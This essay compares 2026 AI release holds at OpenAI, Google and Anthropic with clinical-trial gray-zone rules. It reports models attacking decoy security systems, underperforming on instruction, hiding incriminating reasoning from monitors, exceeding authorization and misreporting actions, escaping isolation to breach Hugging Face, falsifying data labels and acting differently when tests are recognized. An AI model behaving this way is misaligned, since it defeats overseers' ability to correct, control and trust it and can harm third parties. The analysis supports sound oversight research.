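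To test whether the model itself would misbehave, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the Hugging Face incident and added decoy targets, so that a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. With production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol targeted the decoys in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. Astra's result is more reassuring if OpenAI ran many tests than if it ran only a few.

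However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, reported that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitors read the model's written reasoning, and Astra was less likely to write anything incriminating there. It could also underperform in evaluations undetected when OpenAI instructed it to.

OpenAI also ran Astra on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in simulation and counted about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as with GPT-5.6 Sol. Fewer flags are weaker evidence of better behavior when the model is also better at avoiding them. OpenAI responded that the evasion appeared largely in tests where testers asked for it, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall. That may be right, but OpenAI published no rule for weighing the evasion against the lower rate of violations.

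OpenAI released Astra on September 3 as GPT-6 Astra. Organizations in an OpenAI access program called Daybreak got it first, and Axios' *Welcome to the AGI era* (2026) reports that paying users and developers were to follow within days. Only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cyber abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI acknowledged these limits would also block some legitimate work by people trying to fix flaws.

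OpenAI announced in the same post that the model was rated Critical and that its safeguards were adequate, so the framework's requirement to halt development of a Critical model until it has suitable safeguards never caused a separate delay. The whole hold took place while the rating was still unclear.

### GPT-6.1 Astra: which bar did it miss?

On September 28, less than four weeks after that release, OpenAI confirmed that it was holding back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". News reports disagreed about whether it was delayed or canceled. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) called it a delay. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that OpenAI would not release the model, and *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied,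 cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had canceled an October launch. Ray and the Journal seem to have been right, since OpenAI's next Astra release was GPT-6.2.

The bar concerned the model's conduct, and there is no sign that a capability threshold was involved. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports Jain's statement that GPT-6.1 had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One tested whether the model stayed within what the user had authorized, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done. Beaumont adds that the new model was more persistent in finishing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorized behavior. This persistence probably made the model both more useful and more likely to overstep.

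It is less clear whether "no worse than the last model" was OpenAI's actual rule or just Jain's explanation. A rule like that would need a margin for chance. If two models are equally good and their scores vary at random, the newer one will look worse on at least one of two independent tests 75% of the time, and worse on both 25% of the time. But if the margin allows each release a failure rate 10% higher than the one before, the rate can be 61% higher after five releases, even though every model passed.

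OpenAI had also recently updated some of its alignment evaluations. It noted the change on September 22 in the change log of GPT-6 Astra's system card (OpenAI, 2026) and added that model's results on the new versions. OpenAI was right to rescore the old model if it wanted to compare the new one with it. It is unclear whether the two evaluations that GPT-6.1 failed were among those updated.

The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* collected responses from researchers, who mostly approved of the decision but not of how OpenAI had made it. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford said OpenAI had not publicly defined the two standards, and argued that such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, but said the published information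 did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

OpenAI published the system card for the successor, GPT-6.2, on November 17, 50 days after the hold became public. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents GPT-6.2 Astra as its new frontier model for the hardest projects. It is unclear whether OpenAI retrained GPT-6.1 and released it as GPT-6.2, or abandoned it and trained a separate model. The first would count as a hold of about seven weeks and the second as a no-go.

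### Gemini 4 Argon: restricted from the start

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Google said it would withhold its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for now. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that only a limited group would get it.

Argon is the hardest case to classify. Google DeepMind's framework has alert thresholds but does not include the figures, so an outsider can't tell which result, if any, put Argon over one. This is a gray-zone result only if Google was unsure how dangerous the model was, and Google may instead have been quite sure that the general public should not have it yet. It is also unclear whether Google has since widened access.

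### Anthropic's three delays

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had slowed down, but reports differed on what had slowed. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) described a pause in both release and training. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) described a six-week delay in a model's public release and limits on employees' use of it. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) mentioned only training.

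The confusion arises because Amodei's essay describes three separate delays:

- **Pretraining.** Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. The six weeks belong to this delay alone.
- **General release.** In a passage that Johnson quotes, Amodei writes that Anthropic "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". This pushed back some launches, by an unstated amount.
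- **Internal use.** Anthropic delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls.

Rojas (2026) confirms in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the delay did not affect the models already on sale.

The pause in general release is the closest of the three to a gray-zone hold, because Anthropic measured something, found that it fell short of a standard, and began to fix it. But the passage doesn't state the standard or name the models. The pretraining delay differs because there was no model to test. Amodei said that no incident or specific concern prompted it, and that the aim was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety".

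The pretraining delay is the hold that comes closest to having an exit rule. It has a date, and Amodei said that Anthropic could extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", but that statement does not specify what progress would satisfy the company. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the danger from AI depends partly on whether developers will hold a model back "when something looks wrong". That is a good reason to have holds, but it does not give a reviewer a criterion for ending one.

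Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work. Yet Nolan reports that its shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Other factors may have contributed, including rumors that weekend of an Anthropic breakthrough in codebreaking, but the rise is a reason to doubt that investors always punish a delay.

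### How the holds ended

| What the developer held | What was unclear or fell short | How long | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release of a Mythos-class model (Anthropic) | Cyber safeguards | About four months | Release of a safer version in June |
| Release of GPT-6 Astra, and some internal work (OpenAI) | Possible Critical cyber ability | 27 days from announcement | Release, with advanced cyber abilities for testers only |
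| Largest training run (OpenAI) | Security and evidence of alignment | Until August 28 | Restart under new requirements |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | Staying in scope and reporting its actions | Permanent | No release; GPT-6.2 followed |
| General release of Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | Safety concerns | From September 30 | No known end |
| General release of unnamed models (Anthropic) | Misuse classifiers | Unknown | No known end |
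| Full internal use of an unnamed model (Anthropic) | Testing, monitoring and controls | Unknown | Apparently over |
| Pretraining of the next model (Anthropic) | No test result | At least six weeks | Open until at least January |

Five of the eight holds concerned public release. Two of those five ended in release, one ended without release, and two have no known end. The lengths of the holds are approximate. OpenAI had not announced a release date for Astra before August 7, so nobody outside the company knows how many of the 27 days were a delay.

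The list also leaves out any unannounced holds. The Wall Street Journal first reported the GPT-6.1 decision, according to Beaumont, and OpenAI then confirmed it. Amodei gave the Mythos dates while facing criticism, months after the hold had ended. Other models may well have failed a test without anyone outside the developer hearing of it.

Anthropic's August risk report, for instance, covers an unreleased system, Model 2. thezvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can stand in for Anthropic's researchers, against 54.8% for Mythos Preview. thezvi suggests that Model 2 may be too specialized to sell, or too capable or dangerous to release. These explanations would put the model in quite different rows of the table, or in none.

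Missing cases could bias the count in either direction. If developers held three more models without releasing or disclosing them, they released two of six held models, not two of three. Short holds that ended in an ordinary launch are easy to miss too, and counting them would raise the share released. The count also depends on which decisions companies publicize. OpenAI confirmed its GPT-6.1 decision the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, at a time when companies wanted to look careful.

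### The four predictions

Holds did not always end in full release. OpenAI withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra and, in a weaker example, kept GPT-6 Astra's strongest cyber abilities restricted at launch. If every hold had ended in release, the lower standard would have been the real threshold. A skeptic might give these two cases little weight, with some justification.

OpenAI released a successor within 50 days, so withdrawing GPT-6.1 was a much smaller loss than abandoning a product would have been. The company also planned from the start to widen access to Astra's cyber abilities. If GPT-6.2 is a repaired version of GPT-6.1, all three completed release holds ended in release.

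Three cases are also too few to show how good the developers' judgment was. In the 500-task example, with one model in ten unacceptable, reviewers who never made a mistake would release exactly two of three held models 44% of the time. Reviewers who decided by coin toss would do the same 38% of the time, and so would reviewers who said go after 80% of gray results, regardless of whether the model was acceptable.

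Anthropic built safeguards during the Mythos hold, and OpenAI ran new tests and added new protections during the Astra hold. This fits the prediction that a hold needs new information or a real change. But the prediction was also that such holds lead to fewer incidents than idle waiting, and there is no idle hold to compare them with. Anthropic may soon provide something close to one. Lotz reports that the company will try waiting 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using that model in research to improve later ones. Nolan adds that Amodei would like a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days. Whether either wait helps presumably depends on what the staff test in the meantime.

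OpenAI tested the fix for Astra fairly well. It checked that old jailbreaks no longer worked, searched for new ones, and built the decoy test from a real failure. But Barez warned about GPT-6.1 that better scores on the tests that exposed a problem don't show that the problem is gone. That warning also applies to Astra, because OpenAI trained it to respect the kind of limits that the decoy test measures.

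An outsider assessing GPT-6.2 would want to see how it and GPT-6.1 scored on the same versions of the two evaluations that GPT-6.1 failed, and how many candidate models OpenAI tried in between. Lonkar's method divides one error limit among repeated tests and allows a second attempt only a quarter of the first attempt's chance of a false go. OpenAI has not said that it applies a stricter standard after a failure.

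The last prediction, that a wider gray zone requires more testing, can't be checked yet. OpenAI clearly tested Astra more after August 7 than before, and it estimated that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the model use it covers. But it did not publish how many tests went into either the August or the September judgment, so it is hard to tell whether the extra testing resolved the unclear result or whether Astra was so capable that a few more tests of any kind would have resolved it.

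## Where does a release gray zone differ from a clinical one?

An AI model whose release is on hold differs in at least eight ways from a drug whose trial result falls in the gray zone, and some of these differences undermine the calculations behind a three-outcome rule. This comparison is an inference from the statisticians' trial designs and from developers' and testers' reports.

### Chance and bias

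Phase II trials need a gray zone mainly because they have few patients, and a larger trial would make the results depend less on chance. A developer can often run a model on thousands of tasks, so chance matters less. The greater doubt is whether the model will behave in use as it does in testing.

More runs reduce chance error but not a bias that all the runs share. In the 500-task example, a model that takes unauthorized actions in 1% of tasks is unacceptable. Suppose such a model recognizes some tasks as tests and never takes unauthorized actions in those. The developer uses a single cut-off and releases the model if it takes unauthorized actions in fewer than 0.4% of tasks, or at most one task out of 500 or 19 out of 5,000.

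| Share of tasks the model recognizes | Measured failure rate | Chance of release, 500 tasks | Chance of release, 5,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 4% | under 0.001% |
| 40% | 0.6% | 20% | 2% |
| 60% | 0.4% | 41% | 47% |
| 80% | 0.2% | 74% | 99.7% |

The larger test nearly eliminates the mistake if the model recognizes 40% of the tasks, but makes it almost certain if the model recognizes 80%. At 80%, the measured rate is 0.8 percentage points too low, and the extra tasks only reduce the random error around that rate from 0.2 to 0.06 points.

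Contamination, when a model's training data includes a benchmark's tasks or answers, is another source of shared bias. OpenAI built newer hacking tasks for Astra because of this concern. Contamination makes a model look more dangerous in a test of hacking ability, which can cause a false stop. It also makes a model look better behaved in a test of conduct, which can cause a false go.

Testers can also fail to bring out an ability that the model has. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that when Anthropic's safeguards flagged a prompt, most outside testers got a refusal. They could score it as a failure or send the prompt to an older model. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* quotes OpenAI's explanation that, when testing for dangerous abilities, it instead counts refusals as successes to get "a conservative upper bound on performance".

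Suppose a model solves 70 of 100 hacking tasks, fails 10 and refuses 20. If it had attempted the 20 it refused, it could have solved anywhere from 70 to 90 in total. If the cut-off is 80%, the result is unclear, and adding a thousand more tasks with the same share of refusals would not resolve it.

### How often models recognize a test

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models to tell 413 transcripts of tests from 333 transcripts of real use. A model's score is roughly the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of three companies scored higher than its predecessors.

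Li and colleagues also cite a 2025 benchmark of 1,000 transcripts, on which nine frontier models scored up to 0.83 overall and up to 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. These scores aren't strictly comparable with the team's own, because the team chose the most effective questions for each model.

These scores measure what models can do when someone asks them. How often they mention a test unprompted depends heavily on the test. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports that 11 of 15 models did so in fewer than 5% of runs under every condition. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports much higher figures from Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. At a high reasoning setting, Astra mentioned being tested in 41.1% of runs, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra did so in 50.6% of runs.

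Apollo's results also show that a large sample can settle little. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. If chance were the only source of error, the true rate would lie between about 0.10% and 0.27%. Apollo still concluded that the low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because the model recognized tests so often and Apollo had only three days to test it.

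Researchers disagree about whether models behave differently when they recognize a test. The best evidence that they usually don't comes from *Verbalised evaluation awareness in language models*, a study of eight open-weight models on four benchmarks of 500 items each. The researchers ran each model ten times per item and compared the runs that mentioned a test with those that did not. The answers differed by at most 3.7 percentage points. Inserting a sentence about being tested into a model's reasoning, a third of the way through, also had almost no effect. However, these models rarely gave unsafe answers anyway, so recognizing a test could not have made their answers much safer.

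Other experiments found larger effects. In *Value Leakage* (2026), starting each prompt with a note that it was part of an evaluation greatly reduced bias in almost all the models' answers. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment in which researchers suppressed a signal inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that is associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more.

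A model can also recognize a test and change its behavior without mentioning the test. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to use a certain coding style more often in tests than in real use. They then resampled the models' reasoning until they could detect no mention of a test. The difference in how often the models used the style in tests and in real use was still 7 percentage points for one model and 65 for another.

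The bias can go in either direction, because a model may behave worse if it thinks nothing real is at stake. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra simulated hacking exercises without telling it whether the internet was off limits. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra took malicious actions such as attacking outside software projects. It often considered that the setting might be simulated, but AISI could not tell how much this affected its actions.

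A release rule needs a separate result for tests that are too doubtful to score. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognize the test. The remedy is a more realistic test, since repeating the old one would repeat the bias. OpenAI tried this by replaying more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. When a judge model compared Astra's replay with the original, it picked the replay as the real one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart.

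Clinical measures can mislead too. Sorafenib, for example, prolonged lives but shrank few tumors. But a randomized trial cancels any bias that affects both groups equally. A comparison of two models does this only if both recognize tests equally often. In the replayed tasks, Astra mentioned being tested in 9.6% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 2.8%. When OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model had mentioned it, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehavior than Sol. This check is useful, but it misses cases where a model recognizes a test without saying so.

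### What a go leads to

A go in phase II leads to phase III, where a useless drug will probably fail. If 15% of useless drugs pass Shan's trial and 2.5% of those pass phase III (a common limit on false positives), about 0.4% pass both.

A general release puts the model into public use without a further trial. A developer that tolerates one failure would need about 775 tasks instead of 500 to limit an unacceptable model's chance of release to that 0.4%. With the longer test, 18% of acceptable models would not pass at the first attempt, up from 9%.

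A staged release reduces this difference, because the developer can watch early users before admitting others. OpenAI monitors all use of Astra that involves tools, inside and outside the company. But a phase III trial has a control group and a planned end, which a release stage lacks unless the developer adds them. Developers can justify a looser first test only if the next stage is likely to catch the mistakes it lets through.

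### Who has to prove what

In a drug trial, weak evidence hurts the company that wants to sell the drug. If Shan's trial had half as many events but kept the same 15% limit on false go decisions, a worthwhile drug's chance of a go decision would fall from 75% to 57%.

A developer that tests for danger benefits from weak evidence unless its release rule prevents this. If it halves the 500-task test but still allows one failure, an unacceptable model's chance of release rises from 4% to 29%.

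The "cannot rule out" standard corrects this by requiring the developer to show that the model is *not* dangerous. Drug researchers face a similar burden when showing that a lower dose works almost as well as a higher one. This difference is therefore easy to remove by changing the hypothesis and setting the limit on false go decisions first. But those changes only address errors due to chance. A developer with 300 clean tasks can statistically rule out a 1% failure rate and still be wrong if the model recognized the tasks as tests.

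### What happens during a hold

After a phase II trial ends in the gray zone, the company can generally leave the drug unused while it decides what to do. The delay may deprive patients of a useful treatment, but the drug does no further harm. An AI developer may keep using a model internally while it decides whether to release it, so the model could still cause harm during the delay.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the model mainly responsible was a research model intended only for internal use. A rule that covered only public releases would not have applied to it.

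That model also had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products. OpenAI later found that running a model with the standard ChatGPT setup could cut its tendency to attack surrounding systems by a factor of more than 100. More testing is the usual remedy for a gray result, but in this case the harm happened during testing.

Other developers have had similar problems. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, reports that a Meta model still in development hacked an outside system after a testing company made a configuration error. Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

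A hold therefore needs rules for internal use. OpenAI required Astra to pass alignment evaluations before internal use, then began with a restricted deployment before giving more staff access. Rare failures add up when a company uses a model heavily. In the replayed coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehavior, such as using a credential without permission. At that rate, a million tasks would produce about 630 flags.

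A restricted release also exposes people, but it produces evidence about real use. The amount of evidence depends partly on the form of access. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 The System Card* describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as the same model with and without added classifiers, so experience with one does not fully carry over to the other. Restriction can also prevent outsiders from gathering evidence. For example, independent testers could not evaluate the earlier Mythos 5 because Anthropic had not released it publicly.

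Medicine also has some outcomes between go and no-go that expose people to risk. Companies sometimes give unapproved drugs to very sick patients outside a trial, and pilot trials may continue to treat patients while the team makes changes. But those patients normally consent and doctors monitor them, whereas Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's evaluation.

### A model that changes

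Unlike a drug, a model can change during a hold, in which case earlier test results are from a previous version.

Wilson and colleagues allow for a fix after a gray result but assume its effect is never negative. But retraining can improve one property and worsen another. Astra, for instance, was more resistant to misuse than GPT-5.6 Sol but harder to monitor. The test after a fix should therefore also cover properties the developer did not mean to change.

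A developer can put the same model to a new use after release. Less than four weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI updated the model's system card with an appendix on "dots", always-on agents powered by the same model. Tests on short tasks provide little evidence about an agent that runs continuously.

Drug developers make changes too, such as adjusting the dose or, as Wilson and colleagues mention, narrowing the group of eligible patients after phase II. The main difference is that an AI developer may be able to retest a changed model within days, while another drug trial could take years.

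### People who look for failures

Patients in a good trial resemble those who will later take the drug, so its results help predict what will happen in practice. But attackers search for inputs that make an AI model fail and then use them.

Prompt injection is one such attack, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads. In OpenAI's prompt injection tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, up from 96.23%. If attempts were independent, an attacker with 100 tries would have a 19% chance of succeeding at least once, down from 98%. With 1,000 tries, the chance would still be 88%. Real attackers can also share a trick that works, and it may then succeed nearly every time until the developer blocks it.

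An average failure rate is therefore a poor basis for a cut-off. For jailbreaks, OpenAI also reports how often the model withstands every one of a given number of attempts by attackers that adapt to its answers. A developer could decide in advance how many attempts to test and how often the model must withstand them all.

Antibiotics have a partly similar problem, because bacteria can evolve resistance to a drug that worked in trials. But resistance usually spreads much more slowly than a jailbreak posted online.

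### Taking a release back

A developer that hosts a model on its own servers can cut off access to it, much as regulators can withdraw a drug. Either step limits further harm but does not undo the harm already done. Cutting off access may be faster than a drug recall.

A developer cannot recall weights that people have downloaded, and those people can run the model without the developer's filters. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested Kimi K3 both through its developer's service with a filter and from the official weights on another company's servers without one.

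If a developer makes a false go decision and releases a model's weights for download, the model can do harm indefinitely, and the developer can't switch to a restricted release later. The maximum acceptable rate of false go decisions should therefore be lower for these releases, and the model should be tested with any safeguards that users can remove turned off. After a gray result, the developer should keep the weights private.

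### What competitors do

A rival's product can reduce the benefit of holding back an AI model, but it doesn't make an untested drug safer to sell. If a rival offers a similar model, attackers may get the same help there while defenders still lack the held one. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI warned that many other models, including open-source ones, would soon have comparable abilities.

The best cut-off may depend on the date, because extra weeks to fix software flaws may help much less once a comparable model is widely available.

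Drug trials can also become outdated when a better standard treatment appears, but the problem is worse for AI because each developer can cite another's release as a reason to end its own hold. A developer could limit this by stating in advance what kind of rival release would change its cut-offs, and by how much. The rival's model would still provide no evidence about how often the developer's own model fails.

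### Dose escalation and safety monitoring

A dose-escalation study may be a better clinical model for a staged release than a phase II trial. Researchers use these studies, usually part of phase I, to find the highest dose that patients can tolerate. In the classic "3 + 3" design, three patients receive a dose. If none has a severe side effect, the next group gets a higher dose. If one does, three more patients get the same dose, and escalation continues only if none of them has a severe side effect. If two or more of the first three do, escalation stops.

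| True chance of a severe side effect | Chance of a middle result after three patients | Chance that the dose eventually goes up |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24% | 91% |
| 30% | 44% | 49% |
| 50% | 38% | 17% |

This is also a three-outcome rule, and it resembles a staged release because it measures harm and increases exposure in steps. After a middle result, researchers treat three more patients, and those patients' results settle the decision. For an AI model, the "dose" could be the number of users or the abilities available to them. After a gray result, the developer would stay at the current stage until it had collected a fixed amount of new evidence.

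The comparison with a clinical gray zone fails for rare disasters. If a model completes N tasks without a serious incident, the developer can be 95% confident that the incident rate is below about 3/N. If the next stage has ten times as many tasks, a rate at that limit would produce about 30 incidents, whatever the value of N. Escalation is therefore better suited to limited harms, such as a few deleted files, than to harms where even one case is unacceptable. A wider stage may also admit attackers whom the developer kept out of the earlier one.

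Safety monitoring during a trial has a different default, since treatment continues unless the results cross a preset boundary. The halfway check in Shan's second example works this way and uses 5 of the 15 percentage points the design allows for false stops.

This approach suits a hosted system after release, when new data keep arriving and the developer can still cut off access, but it works only if the monitors detect the harm. It is a poor fit for a hold before release, because continuing would mean letting the public use a model whose safety is in doubt.

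Of the three clinical settings, dose escalation is the closest to the staged releases of 2026, in which developers gave selected users access first. Phase II is a better guide to the earlier decision about whether to give anyone outside the company access, and safety monitoring is a better guide to what follows a release.

### Which differences matter most

The differences below are ranked from most to least damaging. The ranking is a judgment based mainly on how well a developer could fix each one by changing the rule.

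| Difference | Damage to the analogy | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Tests may measure the wrong thing | Severe | More realistic tests and a separate result for invalid ones |
| A held model can still do harm | Severe | Limits on internal use and testing |
| Attackers look for failures | Serious | Cut-offs based on repeated, adaptive attacks |
| Nobody can recall downloaded weights | Serious for open-weight models, slight for hosted ones | No publication after a gray result |
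| Rivals change the value of waiting | Moderate | Conditions for changing the cut-offs, set in advance |
| Retraining changes the model | Moderate | A new test for each version |
| No phase III follows a release | Moderate | Stricter limits and monitored stages |
| The burden of proof is reversed | Slight | A starting assumption that the model is dangerous |

The two most damaging differences are hard to fix together. AISI could safely let Astra attack targets because Astra couldn't reach any real networks, but it sometimes noticed errors in the simulation. Giving a model access to real systems would make such a test harder to recognize, but would put other people's systems at risk.

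## Do organisations keep to decision rules they wrote for themselves?

An AI developer that decides whether its own gray-zone result becomes a go or a no-go has a stake in the decision. The same is usually true in medicine, where the company that owns a drug tends to make the phase II decision. Researchers have checked in some detail how well drug companies and trial teams keep to their own rules.

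### Who decides what in drug development

In early 2019, Thömmes and colleagues surveyed a non-representative sample of people who work in drug development in Europe and received 101 answers. When asked who makes decisions about trials, 84% named the study team, 58% to 67% named committees inside the company, and only 16% to 26% named external committees.

The outside bodies that oversee drug trials don't normally tell a company to carry on with a drug after a gray result, but they have other powers. An ethics committee decides whether researchers may enroll patients under a given plan. A data monitoring committee reviews results during a trial and can recommend stopping it, for instance because the drug is hurting people. A regulator can halt a trial and decides whether the company may sell the drug. The FDA also reviews phase II data before phase III begins (Addeo, Weiss and Gyawali, 2019,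 *Association of Industry and Academic Sponsorship With Negative Phase 3 Oncology Trials*).

| Decision | Company drug trial | Frontier AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Where to put the cut-offs | The company | The developer |
| Whether testing may start | Ethics committee and regulator | The developer |
| Whether to stop a harmful test | The company or the regulator, often on a monitoring committee's advice | The developer |
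| What to do after a gray result | The company | The developer |
| Whether the public may have the product | The regulator | Usually the developer |

So the two fields are most alike in the decision that η₀ describes, but they differ in what follows it. A drug company that talks itself into a go decision still has to run phase III and then persuade a regulator.

Pilot trials come closer to having independent decision-makers. Wilson and colleagues describe the decision after a pilot as a joint one involving the trial team, a steering committee, the funder and patients. *Progression from external pilot to definitive randomised controlled trial* (Mellor, Eddy and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 160 publications about pilots, 92% of them without industry funding. Only 35 named the people who would judge the progression criteria, and 26 of those named an independent steering committee.

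### Companies that are slow to stop

In *Organizational Scope and Investment*, Guedj and Scharfstein (2004) studied 235 cancer drugs that entered trials between 1990 and 2002. They compared mature drug companies with early-stage firms, which had not yet successfully developed a drug and often had only one or two in testing.

Guedj and Scharfstein's explanation starts from the rule that a manager should pay for a phase II trial if pX − I ≥ A, where p is the chance of success, X is the value of success, I is the cost of the trial and A is what the company could get for the drug now. A manager who personally gains from continuing the project adds that gain, b, to the left side. Suppose success is worth $100 million, the trial costs $20 million and the drug would sell for $5 million today. The trial is then worth running if its chance of success is at least 25%. If b is $10 million, the manager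 will run it at 15%. The gain might be a job or expertise that is useless elsewhere, and they note that b can also represent optimism.

| | Mature firms | All early-stage firms | Early-stage firms with large cash reserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs moved from phase I to phase II within two years | 45.3% | 61.4% | 75.6% |
| Phase II patients whose tumors shrank | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Drugs moved from phase II to phase III within three years | 34.9% | 13.6% | 3.2% |

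The early-stage firms advanced more drugs and got worse results. Other economists had attributed large firms' better record to experience, which may be part of the explanation. But inexperience doesn't obviously explain why the small firms with the most money did worst. Having plenty of cash could explain it, because a manager who has it doesn't have to convince an outside investor that the next trial is worthwhile.

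The last row shows that these same firms mostly did stop once phase II had produced poor results. They were reluctant to stop after phase I, when the evidence about whether a drug worked was thin. This is roughly what one would expect if self-interest affects decisions mainly when results are unclear, though the comparison with a gray zone is an inference.

The large drug company AstraZeneca found a similar pattern when it reviewed its own research decisions from 2005 to 2010. *At AstraZeneca, Occasion for Introspection* (Bio-IT World, 2014) reports that the company had let an exceptional number of compounds through phase I compared with the rest of the industry, and that a disproportionate number then failed in phase II. Its research head, Mene Pangalos, said that by 2010 the company was among the leaders in putting drug candidates into trials but among the worst at launching them. *AstraZeneca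 now led by science, not commercial milestones, says R&D head* (pharmaphorum) reports that about half of the candidates were backups for other molecules, which made the pipeline look fuller than it was.

Pangalos gave a more specific example in BiotechDispatch's *'Growing' the company rather than 'protecting' it*. When a drug showed signs of being unsafe, the company lowered the dose, normally until the drug no longer worked. Pangalos blamed a system in which scientists were "rewarded simply for putting molecules into the clinic". In the language of pilot trials, lowering the dose was a fix after a worrying result, but it improved safety while ruining efficacy. An AI developer could do the same by training a model to refuse so many requests that it passes a misuse test but is no longer useful.

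AstraZeneca then changed what it rewarded. Pangalos described a move from "milestone seeking" to "truth seeking", in which managers ask scientists whether they believe a drug will become a distinctive medicine. The company also set out five things to get right about each project, including the biological target and the choice of patients. By its own count, the success rate from choosing a drug candidate to completing phase III rose from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016. Because the company changed how it picked drugs as well as how it dropped them, it is unclear how much of the rise came from franker decisions. The case is still some evidence that an organisation can improve its own judgment without being forced to.

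*The highest clinical trial failure rate for any disease in modern medicine* follows BACE inhibitors, a class of Alzheimer's drugs that block an enzyme involved in making amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. A third drug of this class entered phase III after two had shown no benefit, and a fourth did so after the third had failed. The article attributes this to incentives that favored continuing whatever the evidence. That is harsh, since the drugs were not identical and the failures look more predictable in hindsight. But the case does point to a gap in rules that judge one drug at a time, because a weak result is less convincing when several similar drugs have already failed.

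### Phase III without a positive phase II

Addeo and colleagues looked at the problem from the other end. They collected 67 phase III cancer trials that had failed, with 64,600 patients between them, and asked what phase II evidence had come before. They set aside ten because the drug already had approval for a related use. Of the other 57:

- 28 had no phase II trial behind them
- 16 followed a positive one
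- 8 followed a trial that had missed its main goal
- 5 followed a trial that had stated no main goal.

Addeo and colleagues call those last five inconclusive. Nobody had set a cut-off for them, so they don't count as gray under a three-outcome rule.

Industry paid for 42 of the 67 trials and academic groups ran the other 25. The two groups did not differ in how often they went ahead without a positive phase II trial, which suggests that commercial interest is not the only cause. Academic researchers also become attached to ideas, and two of the three academic trials that followed a failed phase II went ahead because a subgroup of patients had seemed to benefit. Four of the five industry trials that followed a failure tested a drug that the sponsor had bought or licensed from a small company. Sponsors may find it harder to drop a drug they have paid for, but four cases are too few to establish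 that.

The sample contains only failures, so it would leave out any trial that succeeded after a company overrode a poor phase II result. The study therefore shows that overriding happens, on both sides, but not how often it happens or how often it is a mistake.

### Do pilot trials follow their own criteria?

Mellor and colleagues reviewed 160 publications, 37 of which reported finished pilots. The table shows how those pilots did against their own criteria and what their researchers decided.

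| Progression criteria | Trials | Main trial feasible or planned | More pilot work | No main trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All met | 17 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Some met | 13 | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| None met | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Unclear | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

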